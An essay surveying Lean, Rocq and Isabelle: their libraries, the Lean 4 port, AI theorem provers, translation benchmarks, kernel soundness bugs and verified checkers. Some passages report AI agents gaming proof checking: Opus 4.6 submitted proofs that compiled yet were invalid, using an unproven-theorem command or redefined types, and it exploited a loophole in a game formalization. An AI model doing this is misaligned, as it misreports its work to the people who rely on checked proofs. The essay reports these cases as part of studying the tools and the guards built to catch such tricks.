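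The libraries also differ in how much their parts depend on one another. Mathlib aims to have one definition of each concept, which every later file uses. Anyone may propose a change, but one of about 30 maintainers has to approve it, and in August 2025 about 1,500 proposals were open. In the AFP, an accepted development stands largely on its own, like a journal article. The AFP has 1,024 entries by 607 authors, and only 26 other entries use the most widely reused one, which is about positions in lists. This understates the sharing, because all entries can also build on the theories that come with Isabelle. In 2022, Commelin found a chain of 162 Mathlib files, each importing the one before it, that ended with a lemma in probability theory, though Morrison thought many of those imports were dubious.

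A single library gives mathematicians a large advantage that line counts don't measure. A theorem about rings applies to every ring in Mathlib, whoever defined it, whereas the AFP has four separate definitions of a category, as Buzzard had pointed out. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), Mathlib's own early description, listed a large, interconnected hierarchy of structures among the library's distinguishing features and attributed its special character to the range of its contributors.

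The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the definition. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told Quanta Magazine that the process has been largely democratic but ends in one decision even where there is no single correct answer. Quanta reports that Mathlib's choices suit number theory and algebraic geometry better than graph theory or category theory. Changing a definition later may also break the proofs that use it. Two AFP authors who disagree, by contrast, can publish separate entries.

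### A hundred theorems

On Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems, HOL Light and Isabelle are still 12 theorems ahead of Lean and 15 ahead of Rocq. Wiedijk calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems rather elementary. He quotes a remark that none of them, apart from the difficult ones, would be a serious challenge "given a week or two".

The list therefore mostly measures how long a system has existed and whether its users cared to fill the gaps. For instance, it has proofs in HOL Light and Isabelle that one cannot trisect an angle with ruler and compass, but none in Lean or Rocq. This gap doesn't show that Lean is too weak for the proof, since people have formalized Scholze's work in it. Theorems also count if they are outside a system's main library, and Lean's entry for the prime number theorem comes from a separate project. The list is still useful as evidence that serious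 formal mathematics did not begin with Lean.

### The odd order theorem in Rocq and Lean

A more direct comparison became possible in 2026, when Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*FORMATHEORIA*) used AI to formalize part of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. Their work includes the odd order theorem, which Gonthier's team had proved in Rocq, then called Coq, in 2012. Both versions follow the same two books, section by section. The Rocq version has 40,549 lines in 34 files, and the Lean version has 626,021 lines in 537 files, about 15 times as many lines.

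This ratio is almost no evidence of a difference between the two logics, which are nearly the same. Some of the difference in length depends on which lines are counted. Gonthier's team developed much of MathComp's group theory for this proof, and those lines count as library code, while the Lean project had to write whatever Mathlib lacked. The Rocq version also uses SSReflect, a proof language designed for brevity. AI wrote the Lean version, with many small helper lemmas that a person might have merged or avoided. In one section, the Lean version has 80 times as many declarations as the Rocq version.

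If writing in Lean added a fixed overhead, the ratio should be roughly steady, but it varies from 0.2 to 34.9 across sections. Lean might even have been expected to benefit from one difference, since its proof freely uses Mathlib's complex numbers while the Rocq proof avoids analysis altogether and uses only algebraic numbers. Buzzard has cited this detour in the Rocq proof as the sort of thing that baffles mathematicians.

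AI-written proofs have made line counts much less informative. Hales reports that pruning cut one AI formalization, on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is over five times as long as Mathlib, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think the code probably has little ongoing value. They describe a team that tried to clean up AI-generated code for sphere packing in 8 dimensions and found it easier to start again, still with help from AI. So most of the millions of lines that AI companies now produce in Lean do not add to Mathlib, the library that attracted mathematicians.

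### The port from Lean 3 to Lean 4

Mathlib's users had already rebuilt the whole library once. Mathlib had about 45,000 lines when de Moura's team started on Lean 4, according to Lean's slides *ICERM 2022* (2022). By the time of those slides, it had almost a million, none of which would run in Lean 4.

The logic and kernel had changed little from a user's point of view, but the syntax and the way users write tactics had changed. The Lean community's *Update on mathport (Dec 2021)* (2021) describes mathport, the program that Carneiro and Daniel Selsam wrote to help move Lean 3 code to Lean 4. One half of mathport translated Lean 3's compiled files so that Lean 4 could import the old theorems, but it didn't produce readable Lean 4 source code. The community could have relied on these imports and written only new material in Lean 4, but it rejected this approach as complicated and fragile.

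The other half of mathport translated the source code as well as it could. If the new library already had a definitionally equal version of a definition, mathport used that version. Otherwise, it made a copy with a marked name. It couldn't translate tactics, so volunteers had to rewrite more than 40,000 lines of them by hand. According to the December 2021 update, it would be hard to find a single translated file that compiled cleanly.

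The file-by-file work began in autumn 2022 with files that depended on nothing else. In *mathlib4 porting status*, Morrison (2022) suggested allowing roughly three days per file along the longest chain of dependencies, which comes to about 16 months for Commelin's chain of 162 files. The volunteers took about 10 months, porting roughly a dozen files a day. Anyone who changed an already ported file in the old library had to make the same change in the new one. In June 2023, with over 90% of the port done, Kudryashov (2023) announced the terms for closing the old library in *Freeze of mathlib3*. Morrison (2023) declared the port complete on 22 July in *Mathlib is open for refactoring!*.

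In translating quickly, volunteers left well over 5,000 notes in the code where a faithful translation had failed, and about 1,500 of them remained two years later. But Baanen and colleagues also describe gains from the move to Lean 4. Lean 3's simplifier, the tactic `simp`, found candidate lemmas by looking at one symbol, while Lean 4's indexes them by their whole shape and so has far fewer to try. Using what they had learned from Mathlib, Lean 4's designers also rebuilt the search that works out, for example, that the real numbers form a ring. And most of Lean 4 is written in Lean, so its users can extend it in the language they already know.

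The port is impressive evidence of how well the community can organize itself. A single library with agreed maintainers could decide to move everything at once, which would be much harder for a thousand separate entries with 607 authors. But anyone with a project outside Mathlib had to port it themselves or leave it in Lean 3.

### Frequent releases and their cost

Lean kept changing after the port. In *The State of Lean*, de Moura (2026) counts 25 releases between July 2023 and January 2026. He argues that some design mistakes only become visible in a library as large as Mathlib, and that it is better to fix them early. He promises that 2026 will be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library.

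Mathlib's maintainers prepare for each Lean release by testing the library against Lean's nightly versions. When they rename a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and produces a warning. Developers of projects outside Mathlib have to keep up with changes on their own, and if that becomes too much work, they may be unable to contribute their results to Mathlib.

AI models also have trouble keeping up with changes to Lean. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a 2026 post from the University of Washington's programming languages group (UW PLSE), describes formalizing a paper on computer arithmetic with Claude Opus 4.7. The model kept using deprecated tactics, such as `push_neg` where current Lean has `push Not`, and later went back to replace them. The post attributes this to the age of the training data. It was only a nuisance, since the model finished all the proofs in about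 two working days. This is also a single case, and the model was never told to avoid deprecated tactics.

Isabelle and Rocq divide the work of maintaining old proofs differently. Palmskog, Tassi and Zimmermann (2022), in *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform*, explain that when a change to Isabelle breaks an AFP entry, Isabelle's developers, rather than the entry's authors, usually repair it. The archive supports only one version of Isabelle at a time, so the repairs are continual. Nipkow (2017), in *AFP statistics*, estimated very roughly that half the lines of an entry change over time. Paulson (2017), also in *AFP statistics*, was proud of this and complained that proofs in certain other systems are "write-only", meaning that people add new ones but almost never revise old ones.

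Since 2015, Rocq's developers have followed a compatibility policy under which users should be able to write code that works in two successive major versions, and a feature should be deprecated in one version before it is removed in a later one. They test each change against a collection of outside projects and write fixes for any that the change breaks. They also distribute several versions of Rocq, each with packages known to work with it.

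Isabelle's archive is the safest of the three for someone who wants a proof to still run in ten years without maintaining it themselves, provided the archive accepts it. Lean was the least stable and still gained mathematicians fastest, so breakage evidently did not deter many of them. It may have deterred people with finished proofs outside Mathlib, but none of these counts would include them.

### How AI groups came to Lean

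Early work on AI and formal proof used whatever system was convenient. OpenAI's GPT-f wrote proofs in Metamath, a very simple system with an explicit proof format, and Metamath's main library accepted 23 of them because they were shorter than the existing proofs. In 2019 researchers at Google built HOList, a training environment for HOL Light, and Kaiyu Yang and Jia Deng built CoqGym, a similar one for Coq. The first attempts to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language with large language models used Isabelle. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the later systems, including DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover, Seed-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, and all of these use Lean. Yang also moved to Lean, and his LeanDojo project extracted 98,734 theorems with their proofs from Mathlib as training data.

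Few of these groups have explained the choice in detail. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. It justifies using formal proof on the grounds that language models are unreliable, which would apply equally to Isabelle or Rocq. The University of Washington post explains that its author chose Lean because he expected Mathlib to make his theorems easier to prove, much as Taylor did.

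Mathlib and earlier adoption by other groups explain the choice of Lean better than de Moura's claim that it is the only tool that is both a serious programming language and a serious proof assistant. His claim is hard to accept as stated, since people have written and verified a whole C compiler in Rocq. Google DeepMind published its collection of formal conjectures in Lean, and a new group that wants to attempt the same problems, or compare its results with AlphaProof's, has an obvious reason to use Lean too.

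Some people worry about so much depending on one system. Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University, who studies how technology has changed mathematics, suspects that Lean may draw mathematicians, without their noticing, towards concepts that are easy to formalize. Riehl thinks mathematicians should use more than one proof assistant, but she isn't sure how practical this is when formalization takes so much effort. That effort is now falling quickly. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported that AI had formalized much of a topology textbook in two weeks, producing 130,000 lines in a proof assistant based on set theory. He predicted that such work might become easy that year "regardless of which proof assistant is used".

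## Tests with AI models: writing proofs and finding errors in the checkers

The first AI systems to do well at formal proof were mostly trained on Lean, so their results can't show whether Lean itself helped. General-purpose models allow a fairer test, because the same model can write Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to prove the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Rocq. The Putnam is a very hard contest for undergraduates. The model had no web access, but it had tools for compiling and debugging Rocq proofs. It divided the work among 141 subagents and proved 10 of the 12 problems in 5,542 lines. The experiment cost an estimated $1,760. Project Numina's agent, which also used Claude, solved all 12 in Lean.

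The two agents had different tools, so the difference of two problems between them means little. The experiment is good evidence that AI can prove hard theorems without Lean, but it doesn't show that Rocq is as easy for AI as Lean.

Other projects report similar results. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (2026), Stérin had the same model reprove the Rocq lemmas behind BB(4), a result about how long a four-state Turing machine can run before it halts, and it proved 258 of 260. Snir Broshi, another Lean chat user, asked whether the model had already trained on the published solution. Stérin agreed that it most likely had, though only four of its proofs matched the originals. He was confident that the solutions to his other tests had never been online. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line Rocq proof about a compiler that Opus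 4.6 produced in about 96 hours. The post's author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. The post also mentions over 100,000 lines of AI-assisted proofs in F*, a verification language from Microsoft.

### Why the scores cannot rank the systems

A larger experiment shows how much a model's score depends on its tools. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026) had a strong model design a set of Rocq tools. It proposed one feature at a time and mostly kept those that helped weaker models solve more problems. The researchers then tested four models on 244 problems, mostly from high-school competitions, with five minutes per problem.

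| Model | Rocq compiler only | Existing Rocq tools | New Rocq tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 80% | 88% |

The new tools raised every model's score by at least 30 percentage points over the compiler alone. Haiku, the weakest model, did better with them than Opus 4.8 did with only the compiler. The time limit probably matters about as much. In an earlier test by Baudart and colleagues, the older Opus 4.6 proved 81% of the same 244 problems with only the compiler, nearly twice the score of Opus 4.8 here.

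Viennot and colleagues also rebuilt their tools for Lean and tested Sonnet 5 on 60 Putnam problems. It solved 33% with the compiler alone, 33% with the rebuilt tools and 42% with a popular set of Lean tools. These figures are not comparable with Sonnet's 80% in Rocq, because the Putnam problems are much harder. The Lean scores might also be too high, because many Lean solutions to these problems are on GitHub and the researchers cannot rule out that Sonnet trained on them or on the popular Lean tools.

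Training on Lean might hurt a model's Rocq score. One feature the researchers tested is called "Lean-ism hints", presumably because models mistakenly write Lean instead of Rocq. The hints produced a net gain of only 2 successes in 120 attempts. None of these experiments compares Lean and Rocq fairly, which would require new problems stated in both systems, equally good tools and the same budget.

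### Can AI translate between systems?

Paulson thinks AI makes the choice of proof assistant matter less, because a model can easily translate a readable proof from one to another. Josef Urban's topology project, in which an AI formalized material from a textbook without Mathlib or Lean's logic, supports a similar conclusion. But it is a single project, and nobody formalized the same textbook in Lean for comparison.

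*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested how well five models translate between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, in all 12 possible directions. It used theorems that people had formalized in all four systems. Some files were self-contained, with their own definitions and axioms. Others came from Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems and relied on each system's library. In one task the models translated only the statements, and in the other they translated the proofs too. A translation counted as a success if the target system accepted the entire file.

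The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 29.1% of the statement translations and 10.5% of the proof translations. For proofs, it succeeded on 29.7% of the self-contained files but only 5.2% of those that used real libraries. Wu and colleagues conclude that mismatched libraries were the largest source of failure they observed. Length probably explains some of the gap, because the files that used libraries contain about twice as many lemmas on average and a single error fails the whole file.

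The logic mattered much less. Translating between systems with similar logics was only slightly easier than translating between systems with different logics, and the direction of translation mattered more. For example, 17.6% of statement translations from Lean to Isabelle passed, but only 4.3% of those from Isabelle to Lean. This fits the evidence from people, who also chose Lean more for its library than its logic.

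These results count against Paulson's word "easily", but the test was harsh because it gave each model only one attempt and no error messages. In the Putnam experiment, about half of the agent's attempts to compile a file failed, but it usually fixed the errors and continued. An agent that can do this would surely translate far more than 10.5% of the proofs. In one small example from Baudart and colleagues, their agent translated a Lean version of a problem into Rocq and proved it in about an hour.

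### Sledgehammer and readable proofs

Paulson also argues that Isabelle suits AI particularly well. His main reason is sledgehammer, a tool that sends the current goal and relevant library facts to outside automatic provers. When one succeeds, sledgehammer suggests a short proof for Isabelle to check. Paulson finds AI-written proofs messy but easy to tidy with sledgehammer. He also finds them legible, since an Isabelle proof usually states its intermediate results. He says his experience is limited to Claude, but mentions recent research in which models call sledgehammer themselves.

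Paulson gives no measurements. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Isabelle was among the easiest languages for models to write statements in but the hardest for proofs, with success rates between 1.9% and 3.2%. These results offer poor support for Paulson's claim, but they aren't a fair test of it, because models that write a whole file in one attempt can't run sledgehammer along the way.

A test in Rocq gives a rough idea of how much automation can add. A tool that tries a range of standard automatic tactics solved 21% of Viennot and colleagues' 244 problems by itself, though most of those it solved were easy. Sledgehammer is much stronger than such a tool, so it could plausibly help a model more. The case for Isabelle's readability is also plausible, but readability may matter less for very long proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that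 Levent Alpöge released the claimed proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Probably no notation would make a proof of that length easy to read.

### AI finds bugs in the kernels

The same models can look for errors in the proof assistants. The usual goal is a proof of False, a statement that no sound system can prove and from which anything follows. In March 2026, Stérin reported that Opus 4.6 had found seven such proofs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. But experts had given the model more precise hints about Rocq, so this is only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was better.

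By the summer, people had found soundness bugs in Lean too. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026), and the developers published a fix on 22 July. That bug didn't affect comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest. Three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on another bug, which did affect comparator, according to the next release notes (Lean, 2026).

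In that case the kernel had skipped a check on nested inductive types, data types whose definitions use the new type inside another one, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. An ordinary proof wouldn't have triggered the bug, because the part of Lean that reads users' code performs the missing check. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

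The outside checker that also accepted Kumar's proof was nanoda, written by Chris Bailey. It performed the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but a separate bug let the proof through. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported Lean's bug, but Kumar's project used an older version of nanoda. De Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

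Breitner, a Lean developer, says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Agents do cheat in simpler ways that don't require a kernel bug. When Opus 4.6 worked on the 244 Rocq problems with only the compiler, 20 of its 46 failures were invalid proofs that compiled without errors. Of these, 14 used a command that accepts a theorem without a proof, and the other 6 redefined a type to get around the original statement. Baudart and colleagues added a tool that catches both tricks.

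### Small kernels or second checkers?

Paulson responded to the Collatz affair by saying that Lean has too much in its kernel. Higher-order logic starts with a few axioms, and Isabelle's developers wrote programs that construct recursive data types and functions from them. The kernel checks each step of the construction, so a mistake in these programs may make a definition fail but cannot produce a false theorem. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel itself handles recursive types, and a mistake there can lead it to accept a false theorem. Paulson says that a number of Rocq's soundness bugs came from pattern matching in recursive functions, and the Collatz bug also fits his argument.

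He is less convincing when he blames proof objects for the size of these kernels. He says he isn't sure why dependent type theories cannot derive recursion from something simpler, but Lean's can. In August 2026 Breitner announced a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones. The rest are probably in the kernel because of definitional equality. Breitner's tool proves the rules for computing with these types as theorems, but Lean's type checker needs rules that it can apply by computation alone. If so, the kernel is large because of Lean's logic, and would have to be even without proof objects.

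Paulson also wrote, on 30 July, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam, now at OpenAI, had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel. These led to six fixes, and nanoda caught all of the mistakes. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel's soundness bugs could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

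Second checkers do catch errors, so Paulson's statement, taken literally, is now out of date. But Selsam was looking for bugs on purpose. Neither Paulson nor de Moura gives an example of a second checker exposing a false proof submitted in good faith. This may be because honest proofs almost never run into soundness bugs.

A second checker helps only if it is written independently. Lean4Lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had adapted the faulty code from it.

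Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. Paulson says they were few, and far fewer than in "certain other systems", but more than in HOL Light or HOL4. He gives no counts, which would be hard to interpret anyway because the number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked. Breitner says people found more bugs in other proof assistants too once strong models were available. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson's top recommendation is Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

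### Verified checkers for Lean

In October 2026 Lean also began to ship with verified checkers. Breitner had first tried something close to the LCF approach. He had Claude modify nanoda so that it justified each step of a Lean proof in a small system for set theory. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. A verified checker avoids this slowdown because it is proved correct once and then doesn't have to justify each step.

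Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche and proved it correct under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel.

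Some risks remain. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so a bug in that kernel could have hidden an error, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still make the program behave wrongly. To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both versions in the same way.

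The first major test of these checkers was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof object. Within a day, the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers in different programming languages had all accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers ran on the exported proof, so malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere.

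This is the best argument so far for keeping proof objects, because sceptics could use whichever checker they trusted without running Alpöge's code. Paulson's complaint about memory is still partly valid, though. De Moura concedes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest AI-written developments, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### Is it the right theorem?

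Even a proof that all these checkers accept could be a proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard's November post on Xena discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

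A formal statement can also look right but be too weak. Wu and colleagues took 322 translated statements that Lean had accepted and tried to prove each one equivalent to the original. They succeeded for 174, or 54%. The automatic search for proofs was limited, so some of the others may also be equivalent. In 16 cases, the search could show only that the original implies the translation, which suggests that the translation had lost part of the meaning.

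Rocq has the same problem. One of the Putnam problems concerns a game in which a player who cannot move loses, and the first formal version allowed a strategy of never moving. Opus 4.6 used this loophole to prove the theorem trivially. When the researchers asked it to close the loophole, it spent about nine hours on a stronger version before concluding that the whole formulation was flawed. It found a proper proof only after they showed it a better formulation that another group had written in Lean.

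Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Alpöge had announced a proof of the stronger generalized Riemann hypothesis, but the communities' certificate covers only the ordinary one. Most new theorems have no already examined statement in a library, so in any proof assistant, someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses.
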